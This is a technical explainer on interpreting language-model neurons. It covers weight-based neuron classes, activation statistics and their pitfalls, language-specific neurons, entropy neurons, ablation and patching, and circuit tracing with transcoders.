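In all 12 models, the typical similarity was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, about 25% of all neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, rising to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons appeared mostly in the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle layers add related information, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, and that the last layers remove information that is no longer useful for the prediction. They have not tested this by ablating the neurons.

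A neuron's class does not fully determine what it does. One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B reads and writes a direction related to "again". When "again" is a plausible next word, the gate total is slightly negative and SiLU turns it into a small negative number, so the neuron reinforces "again" instead of suppressing it. Gate and up weights can also look unrelated but both detect the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1).

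Gurnee and colleagues used weights to study how neurons affect later parts of GPT-2. From about halfway through the model, more and more neurons promote a specific set of tokens, such as years. Near the very end, many more neurons suppress such a set. They found nearly the same pattern in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Both kinds show up clearly in the weights, but other neurons, including some that change how confident the model is, have hardly any direct effect on which token scores highest.

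They also looked for neurons that switch off attention heads, the parts that make up an attention layer. A head often does almost nothing when it attends only to the start-of-text marker, so the researchers searched for neurons whose output weights should push a head towards that marker. They then removed one such neuron's contribution from a head's input. The head attended less to the marker and produced a larger output, which confirmed the function suggested by the weights.

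### Does late depletion conflict with early suppression in OPT?

Voita and colleagues found that most early token detectors in the OPT models suppress the tokens that activate them. Gerstner and Schütze find enrichment in early-middle layers and depletion later, and argue that this calls into question how far the OPT result generalises to gated models. But they compare a neuron's output weights with its own input weights, while Voita and colleagues compared the output weights with the output vectors of the tokens the neuron detects.

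A neuron can suppress its token and still count as an enrichment neuron. Suppose that the residual stream has two numbers, one for the word "weather" and one for the topic of forecasts, and that the token "weather" is (1, 0) both when the model reads it and when it predicts it. A neuron has input weights (1, 3) and output weights (−1, 2). The word alone gives a total of 1, so the neuron is active. Its output lowers the score of "weather" and adds information about the topic. The similarity between its input and output weights is

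$$\frac{1 \times (-1) + 3 \times 2}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.71$$

which is well above the threshold for enrichment.

The studies also describe different groups of neurons, so their results are compatible. Token detectors make up less than 0.5% of the neurons in the first half of the largest OPT model. Even if all of them were depletion neurons, they would barely affect the typical similarity in a layer.

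There may still be a real difference between gated and ungated models. Gurnee and colleagues measured the similarity between each neuron's input and output weights in GPT-2, which is ungated, and found that the two are nearly opposite for many neurons in the first quarter of the model. This is a fairer comparison with the gated models because it uses almost the same measure. But these neurons are active very often, while a token detector is active on only a few tokens, so they are probably not GPT-2's equivalent of OPT's token detectors. To settle the question, researchers could calculate the input-output similarity of the OPT detectors and look for token detectors in a gated model.

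### What each method costs

The number of correlations grows with the square of the number of neurons. Two GPT-2 medium models have 98,304 neurons each, so there are 9.7 billion pairs between them. Storing all their activations for 100 million tokens would take about 39 terabytes at two bytes each (Gurnee and colleagues write 36 petabytes, apparently a slip for terabytes). They avoided this by keeping running sums for each neuron and each pair, which takes about 39 gigabytes at four bytes per pair.

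The estimates below are for the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, which has 1.4 million neurons. They assume 10 million tokens where the method uses text, and one A100 GPU running at the speed that OPT's developers reached in training:

| Method | Needs text? | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of input and output weights | No | Under a second |
| Vocabulary projection for every neuron | No | About 7 seconds |
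| Activation counts | Yes | About 1 hour |
| All correlations with a second model of the same size | Yes | About 74 hours |

These times leave out loading the model and moving data, which would make up most of the total in the first two cases. Comparing every neuron's input and output weights takes about as much arithmetic as processing a single token. The correlations took more computation in practice than estimated. Dravid and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs for about 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours, to match two models of around 30 billion parameters. Matching two models of around 100 million parameters took 4 GPU-hours.

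Gurnee and colleagues suggest speeding up the search by comparing only neurons at similar depths, because a neuron's best match in another GPT-2 run is usually in a nearby layer. If each of the 48 layers in the 30-billion-parameter model were compared with only five layers of the other model, the estimated time would fall from 74 hours to about 10. This restricted search is more likely to miss matches between models from different families, because their corresponding neurons may be at different depths.

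## When does an activation statistic mislead about what a neuron does?

Researchers usually want to know more about a neuron than when it is active and what it writes, such as whether the model needs it and what for. A neuron that is never active may still be used, and a neuron that is active on a theme may not encode that theme. A selective neuron may be unimportant, and a neuron whose output weights favour no tokens may still have an effect.

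### "It is never active, so the model doesn't use it"

Voita and colleagues counted a neuron in the OPT models as dead if it was inactive at all of 20 million token positions. Suppose that a neuron is active at a fraction $p$ of positions and that the positions are independent. The probability of seeing no activations at $n$ positions is then

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a neuron is active at a fraction $p$ of positions, the chance that it is never active in a sample of $n$ independent positions is about $e^{-pn}$, which is 5% when $pn$ is about 3. If a neuron is never active in 20 million positions, we can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 3/20,000,000, or 1.5 in 10 million. But a neuron that is active at 1 in 10 million positions has a 14% chance of looking dead in the sample, and it would be active about 18,000 times in the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training corpus.

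Most of the apparently dead neurons probably have a frequency below 1 in 10 million, because there are so many of them. If every neuron in a layer had that frequency, 86% would be active at least once in the sample. For 70% of the layer to stay inactive, as in some layers of the 66b model, the shared frequency would have to be about 1 in 56 million. A neuron with that frequency would still be active about 3,200 times in the training corpus.

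Positions within a document are not independent, which weakens the bound. A neuron that responds to recipes in Welsh might be active hundreds of times in one document and in no others, so the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. If the neuron were never active in a sample of 10,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, that would only show that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents activate it. If the sample contained no Welsh, it would show nothing about how the neuron responds to Welsh.

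Ablating an apparently dead ReLU neuron on the same sample changes nothing, because its output is already zero. A better check is to repeat the count on text from new sources and see whether any of the neurons become active. Wild and Anderson's experiment held apparently dead neurons at zero for the rest of training, which gives stronger evidence that a model can do without them, at least on ordinary text.

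For some neurons, researchers could prove that no text activates them. Before an OPT neuron reads the $d$ numbers of the residual stream, layer normalisation gives them an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies them by learned gains $g$ and adds learned offsets $c$. The normalised vector can be no longer than $\sqrt{d}$, so the total that the neuron computes cannot exceed

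$$\sqrt{d}\,\lVert g \odot k\rVert + c\cdot k + b$$

where $k$ is the neuron's input weights, $g \odot k$ is those weights multiplied one by one with the gains, and $b$ is the neuron's bias, a constant that the model adds to the total. If this maximum is below zero, the neuron is dead on every possible text. If it is above zero, the question stays open, because real text may never come close to the maximum.

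### "It is active on this theme, so it encodes the theme"

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the answer can depend on where the passages come from. They studied BERT, a Google language model, using the vector that its last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of this vector, not neurons in an MLP layer. The sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 had clear but unrelated themes:

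| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They describe an event on a particular date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or bag |

Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions would probably have concluded that the coordinate represents songs.

To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators groups of ten sentences without revealing whether they had picked the sentences by activation or at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups for single coordinates, 82% of the groups for random directions in the same space, and 14% of the groups of randomly picked sentences. The result for random directions is the most damaging, because there is no reason to expect a random mixture of coordinates to have a meaning of its own.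 Across four datasets, each coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Similar sentences lie close together, so those at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ from one dataset to the next.

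Some coordinates do have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. It did for 23–30% of coordinate-token pairs in a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four.

MLP neurons may be less prone to the illusion, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Researchers can still guard against it with little effort by collecting top passages from several datasets, and by inspecting random directions in the same way to see how often people find patterns in them.

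### Testing a written explanation

Top passages also leave out text that activates a neuron less strongly and similar text that doesn't activate it at all. These omissions matter for automatic explanations. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by asking GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real values. About 1,700 descriptions, the top 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of them.

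For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether these activated the neuron in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for phrases that did activate the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those fit the description. On average, 64% of GPT-3.5's phrases activated the neuron, and 50% of the corpus phrases fit the description. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

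A description can score highly despite such errors, because the scoring used only ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. For example, suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 does, the chance is about 0.5%. Among the 300 descriptions, higher scores did not go with fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1).

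The 50% figure is probably too harsh. Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero, and GPT-2 uses GELU, so their test included activations too small to matter. The same rule makes the 64% figure generous, because even a tiny activation counted as a success, and more than a third of the phrases that should have activated the neuron still did not do so even weakly.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. For example, a model might complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". A researcher then reruns the prompt, replacing the activations of the supposed year neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model should now answer "2001". Huang and colleagues ran similar swaps on tasks such as converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities. They picked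 neurons by their descriptions, at random, or by a simple activation statistic that favoured neurons active on the relevant words and inactive on the others.

Swapping neurons picked by description had about as much effect as swapping random ones, except on tasks with numbers, where it had somewhat more. Swapping neurons picked by the activation statistic had a much larger effect than either. In the first layer, the top 20% by this statistic produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the statistic used the test sentences themselves, but it suggests that simple activation data can identify useful groups of neurons even when written descriptions of the same neurons cannot. The researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

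Huang and colleagues also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough to describe neurons. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's description is "mentions of pizza and related food items", it isn't clear whether pasta should activate it. A short program that decides which phrases count would be easier to test, and they suggest using such formal languages to describe groups of neurons instead of single ones.

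### "It is selective, so it is important"

Models that handle several languages are a good place to test this conclusion, because it is easy to tell which language a text is in. Many studies use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It measures how far a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. If $p_l$ is a neuron's activation frequency on text in language $l$, then

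$$q_l = \frac{p_l}{\sum_{m} p_m} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_l q_l \log q_l$$

A low value means a selective neuron. Here are four invented neurons and three languages:

| Neuron | English | French | Hindi | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 18% | 0.39 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.10 |
| C | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.39 |
| D | 95% | 95% | 40% | 1.03 |

Neuron A has 5%, 5% and 90% of its activity in the three languages, so its LAPE is low. Neuron B has the highest LAPE possible with three languages, log 3. Neuron C is as selective as A but hardly ever active, so researchers also require a neuron to be among the more active ones in at least one language. From the neurons that meet this requirement, they typically take the 1% to 5% with the lowest LAPE. They would not pick neuron D, although it is active less than half as often in Hindi as in the other languages.

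Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the result also depends on which languages researchers include. If researchers add Marathi and neuron A is active on 18% of the Marathi text too, its LAPE rises from 0.39 to 0.90, although the neuron hasn't changed.

LAPE measures how exclusively a neuron activates for one language, not how much the model relies on it to process that language. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,492 Tibetan-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 681 for Chinese and 61 for English, although about 95% of the model's training data is in English. The model presumably processes English mostly with neurons it also uses for other languages.

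A neuron that is selective for a language may be responding to its writing system. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) transcribed text in Hindi and other languages into the Latin alphabet without changing the words, then repeated the LAPE selection. The overlap between the neurons selected for the original and transcribed text, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, was usually below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. When they shuffled the words in each sentence, the overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, so the low overlap after transcription doesn't simply come from an unstable selection method. Larger models could also translate the transcribed text fairly well, so they had not merely failed to understand it. Changing one property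 of a text at a time is the best check on what a selective neuron responds to.

### Does altering language neurons improve a skill?

Mondal and colleagues tested whether LAPE neurons could help a model apply what it has learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on English examples of a task and tested it in other languages, while fixing the neurons for the test language at their average activation or at zero. In XNLI, the model has to judge how two sentences are logically related, and in XQuAD it has to find the answer to a question in a passage. The scores are percentages of correct answers for XNLI and of exactly matching answers for XQuAD:

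| Task and language | Unaltered | Neurons at average | Neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |

Fixing the language neurons at their average activation, which should strengthen the language, raised scores by at most 2 points and drastically lowered one score. Training these neurons on the task didn't help either. Mondal and colleagues conclude that they do not help a model transfer skills between languages.

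Setting the neurons to zero lowered XQuAD scores by 9 to 23 points, so their additional claim that this does little harm holds for XNLI but not for XQuAD. This may be because XNLI only requires one of three labels, while an XQuAD answer is a piece of text in the test language. The neurons may matter more for producing a language than for reasoning about the meaning of text in it.

Gurgurov and colleagues showed that altering LAPE neurons can change the language a model writes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions in 21 languages. For each question, they switched off the neurons for its language and added the average activations of the neurons for another language. The model answered in the intended language 42% of the time when they used the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, and 55% of the time when they used 5%. The model was harder to steer towards languages that are probably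 rare in its training data. When the researchers switched off the English neurons without adding activations for another language, the model answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian.

They also report better scores on translation and other tasks, though most of the gains are modest. They think their results differ from those of Mondal and colleagues because they added to the activations instead of replacing them, tested more languages, and did not first train the model on the tasks. Another possible explanation for translation is that a model without such training sometimes answers in the wrong language, so steering could raise its score without improving its understanding of the text.

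Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, measured both effects in 18 languages. Strengthening a language's own neurons changed average scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and the test. Strengthening another language's neurons lowered the average in 17 of 18 combinations of model and test, by up to 7.2 points. The researchers also report that steering succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, but they counted as a success any increase in the probability of an answer in the target language relative to the same answer in the original language, whether or not the model wrote that answer. By this measure, setting Gemma 2 2B's English neurons to zero also steered it from Indonesian towards English in every case. Zero may have strengthened these neurons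 instead of switching them off, because Gemma uses GELU and their activations may normally be slightly negative on Indonesian text.

Together, these studies give good evidence that LAPE neurons influence which language a model writes in, but little evidence that strengthening them makes the model better at that language.

### Comparing whole distributions instead

LAPE misses any difference between languages that doesn't affect how often an activation is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares all of a neuron's activation values. If $f_1(v)$ and $f_2(v)$ describe how common each activation value $v$ is in two languages, their overlap is

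$$\int \min\big(f_1(v), f_2(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups whose activations overlap as little as possible, then selects the neurons with the least overlap. For example, a neuron might always be near −0.2 on English text and near −0.05 on French and Hindi. An "above zero" rule would count it as inactive in all three languages, but its values perfectly separate English from the other two.

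To test the neurons selected by the new method, the researchers replaced their activations with the average for the other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, this harmed predictions in the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as doing the same to LAPE neurons. The difference was greatest in English, where altering LAPE's 61 neurons did no measurable harm, while altering the new method's neurons multiplied the model's perplexity on English Wikipedia text by about 4.4. LAPE misses most of the new method's English neurons because their average activation on English text is negative.

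This test could favour the new method, which selects the neurons whose activations differ most between languages, so replacing those activations changes them a lot. To check this, the researchers shifted randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations, which did only about 1% as much damage. Altering the neurons selected by the new method also lowered accuracy on a reading test in the target language by an average of 4.9 points, from about 47%, and hardly affected other languages. A model can therefore need certain neurons for a skill even if strengthening language neurons does little to improve it.

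The method found almost no neurons specific to Chinese, because most neurons that respond to Chinese also respond to other languages, especially Japanese. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so this is consistent with Verma and colleagues' finding that script matters more than language.

Altering LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage to the model's English, but using them to steer the model from other languages produced English output 97% of the time. The steering also suppressed the neurons for the original language. Because English is the model's main language, that suppression alone may have been enough to make it switch. Repeating the experiment without altering the English neurons would show whether they contribute anything.

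### "Its output weights favour no tokens, so it does nothing"

Vocabulary projection can miss a neuron that acts through the normalisation before the final conversion to logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such neurons, called entropy neurons, which make a model more or less confident while hardly changing which token it ranks as most likely.

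Suppose that the residual stream has three numbers and that the output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1, 0) for "dog". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the final normalisation divides the residual stream by its length and multiplies it by 10. A neuron that writes (0, 0, 12) has a vocabulary projection of zero for both tokens, but it still affects the prediction:

| | Residual stream | After normalisation | Probability of "cat" |
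|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (4, 3, 0) | (8, 6, 0) | 88% |
| With the neuron | (4, 3, 12) | (3.1, 2.3, 9.2) | 68% |

The neuron makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks the first two numbers more. "Cat" is still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

In the smallest version of GPT-2, about 12 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to these. To confirm that the neurons work through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of six entropy neurons with their averages, both with the normalisation factor free to change and with it held fixed. Holding it fixed made the effect on the model's loss much smaller for the entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in other models, including Llama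 2 7B.

Entropy neurons seem to keep the model from being confidently wrong. In one experiment, the researchers repeated a 100-token passage, which made the second half of the input very predictable. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average for the first half, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the model became much more confident. On ordinary text, the same neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large losses when the model was confident and wrong.

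Such neurons have unusually large output weights that affect all tokens about equally, so researchers can look for them without running any text. To confirm what a neuron does, researchers should ablate it and examine the whole probability distribution, not just the most likely token. Many neurons in earlier layers also have uninformative projections, but that is because they pass information to later layers.

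Even a clear projection can suggest the wrong effect. Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia-410M that suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so the neuron brings its predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, although the projection might suggest the opposite.

### "Removing it changes nothing, so it does nothing"

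Ablation measures what happens without a neuron, but the rest of the model may make up for the loss. Suppose that neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 on the word "river", and that two neurons in a later layer together compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B) - \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$$

Suppose a model's output is 1 if neuron A or neuron B is present, and 0 only if we remove both. If we removed them one at a time, the output would stay at 1, and we would wrongly conclude that the model needs neither. Real models have many near duplicates, like those Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, so removing one neuron may reveal little about what the group does.

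Normalisation can also compensate for a neuron's removal. In the three-number example, suppose the residual stream is (6, 0, 8) and one neuron contributed half of it, (3, 0, 4). The stream's length is 10, so normalisation leaves it unchanged, and "cat" has a logit of 6. Without the neuron, the stream is (3, 0, 4), with length 5, and normalisation doubles it back to (6, 0, 8), so the logit is still 6. Real neurons rarely point in exactly the same direction as the rest of the stream, but normalisation can still hide part of their effect.

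To detect compensation, researchers can ablate likely duplicates together as well as separately. They can also compare a neuron's total effect with its direct effect, which they measure by holding the later layers and the normalisation factor at their original values. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the later layers or the normalisation have compensated. Circuit tracing has a similar problem because researchers use ablation to check its results.

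The replacement value can matter even more. Mondal and colleagues selected a second set of language neurons in Mistral Nemo by a different method. Setting these neurons to zero changed XQuAD scores by at most 5 points. Setting each one to its own 10th percentile, a low but normal value, reduced the scores to 0 in all three languages. This result doesn't prove that the neurons are essential, because fixing many neurons at low values everywhere may create a combination that never occurs in ordinary text. Researchers should therefore try several replacement values and compare the results with those from altering random neurons by the same amount.

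### What each claim needs

| Claim about a neuron | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It is rarely or never active on a certain kind of text | Counts from many separate documents of that kind |
| No text can activate it | A calculation from the weights showing that its total is always below zero |
| It responds to a theme | Top passages from several datasets, plus new examples that fit the theme and others that don't |
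| It responds to one property, such as a language and not its script | Versions of the same text that differ only in that property |
| The model uses it for a task | Ablation or swapped activations during the task, compared with equally large changes to random neurons |
| Altering it steers the model's behaviour | A change in the text that the model writes, with no other neurons altered |
| Strengthening it improves a skill | Higher scores on new test questions than the unaltered model, and than the model with random neurons strengthened |
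| It has no effect | No change in the whole probability distribution when researchers ablate it, alone and together with likely duplicates, on text that activates it |

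## How does circuit tracing work, and what does it cost?

Ablating one neuron can show that a model uses it for a task. A circuit is a claim about which units the model uses and which of them affect which others. Testing every unit separately takes many runs, so researchers estimate most of the effects from gradients or train a second network whose units are easier to trace. Training that second network takes the most compute.

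### Activation patching

Activation patching is the technique that Huang and colleagues used when they swapped activations between prompts to test supposed year neurons. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", and measures $m$, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The researcher then reruns the France prompt with one neuron's activation from the Italy prompt. With invented numbers:

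| Run | $m$ |
|---|---|
| France prompt | 4 |
| Italy prompt | −3 |
| France prompt, neuron A from the Italy prompt | 1 |
| France prompt, neuron B from the Italy prompt | 4 |

Patching neuron A removes 3 of the 7 points that separate the two prompts, so A carries information about the country. Neuron B may have nothing to do with the answer, or other units may compensate for the change. B could also detect questions about capitals, in which case its activation is the same on both prompts and patching it changes nothing, even if the answer depends on it.

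Researchers can patch a connection in the same way, by changing only what one unit receives from another. Each test takes a forward pass. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons, so patching each one at each position of a five-token prompt takes about 184,000 passes. Testing the connections between neurons takes far more passes.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

A gradient shows how much $m$ would change if an activation changed slightly. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on the other, the estimated effect of patching it is

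$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons, so two forward passes and one backward pass can replace the 184,000 forward passes. However, the estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly.

Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU($a$ − 1) and $m$ is three times its activation. If $a$ falls from 3 to 0, $m$ falls from 6 to 0, a change of −6. The gradient at $a$ = 3 is 3, so the estimated change is 3 × (−3) = −9. The error is larger when $a$ rises from 0 to 3. The later neuron is inactive at $a$ = 0, so the gradient is zero and the estimated change is 0 instead of 6.

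*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses a more reliable version based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 3 for two-thirds of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2, which gives the correct change of −6.

### Faithfulness and completeness

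Researchers often rank connections by their estimated effects and keep the smallest set that preserves most of the model's behaviour, typically at least 80%. Rai and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(G)$ is the result for the full model, $m(C)$ is the result when everything outside the circuit is patched from the other prompt, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when everything is patched. If these are 4, 2.6 and −3, the faithfulness is 5.6/7, or 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the whole model, and it can also be negative.

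A faithful circuit may still leave out parts that the model uses. One way to test completeness is to do the reverse, patching the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone:

$$r(C) = \frac{m(G \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A complete circuit should leave $r$ near zero. If $m(G \setminus C)$ is 0.5 in the same example, $r$ is 3.5/7, or 0.5, so the rest of the model still produces half of the behaviour. The two scores don't have to add up to 1. If either of two neurons can produce the full behaviour without the other, a circuit with only one of them scores 1 on both.

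### Replacing neurons with learned features

Even a faithful circuit is hard to understand if its neurons are polysemantic. Researchers have therefore trained separate networks to find units with clearer meanings. Sparse autoencoders, which Ye and colleagues compared with neurons, compute features $z$ from a vector of activations $x$ and then try to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

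Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ plus a penalty on the size of the features, which keeps most of them inactive.

These features describe what a model represents at one place, but not how it computes one feature from another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that a typical feature is a mixture of many neurons. To follow its effect through an MLP layer, a researcher has to account for all those neurons' nonlinearities, and the result holds for only one input.

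A transcoder uses the same equations but learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. It is itself an MLP layer, wider than the original and with far fewer units active at once. Because it replaces the neurons, a feature's direct contribution to a later feature at the same position is simply

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i$ its output weights and $e_j$ the later feature's input weights. If $d_i$ is (0, 3, 1) and $e_j$ is (1, 1, −1), their product is 2 on every text. An activation of 2 contributes 4, and an activation of 0.5 contributes 1.

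Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than autoencoder features. They read the passages that most strongly activated 50 random features of each kind, all from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind they were looking at. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so the two kinds were about equally interpretable.

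### Cross-layer transcoders

With one transcoder per layer, the same feature often appears in layer after layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt about Copenhagen, where one path had seven Copenhagen features in a row. The paper, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, proposes using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer. In the Copenhagen example, a single stage at layer 1 replaces the whole chain.

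The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all the features up to that layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and each $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is a separate block of output weights. In a model with $L$ MLP layers, features in the first layer need $L$ blocks, those in the second need $L-1$, and those in the last need one. The total is

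$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

| Layers | Blocks with one transcoder per layer | Blocks in a CLT |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 78 |
| 16 | 16 | 136 |
| 32 | 32 | 528 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,080 |

Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of blocks, even if each layer has as many features as before.

### Making a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Replacing the MLP layers' outputs with the CLT's gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the CLT's output and the real MLP output at every layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values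 in the original model.

The corrected model produces exactly the original output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the CLT works in the same way as the model. They are added so that the contributions to each feature add up. With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's input, before its activation threshold is applied, is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the corrections, which appear in the attribution graph as error nodes. The graph has one edge for each contribution.

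In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and these promote "DAG".

A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of edges, then

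$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 1 in 500 edges.

The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. For example, they put three features for different spellings of "digital" in one group, because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. No automated grouping method they tried covered all the cases they needed.

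### How much of the model does the CLT capture?

Without the corrections, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original model's top prediction on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

In a graph with corrections, the error nodes show how much the CLT misses. Suppose that an output gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from an error node, and that F gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. Only 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. This is the graph's replacement score. The completeness score is more generous, because it averages the explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence:

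$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.66$$

This score measures how well the CLT covers the model's computation, and is different from the patching test for completeness.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for CLTs on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

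The Anthropic researchers also compared CLT features with the model's own neurons, after setting every neuron activation below a threshold to zero. They raised the threshold until the remaining activations were about as easy to interpret as features from their smallest transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder combined accuracy, sparsity and interpretability substantially better than the neurons did. But the threshold also removes large negative activations, and this would put neurons at a disadvantage if the research model has gated layers. Researchers can also make graphs from neurons without training a CLT.

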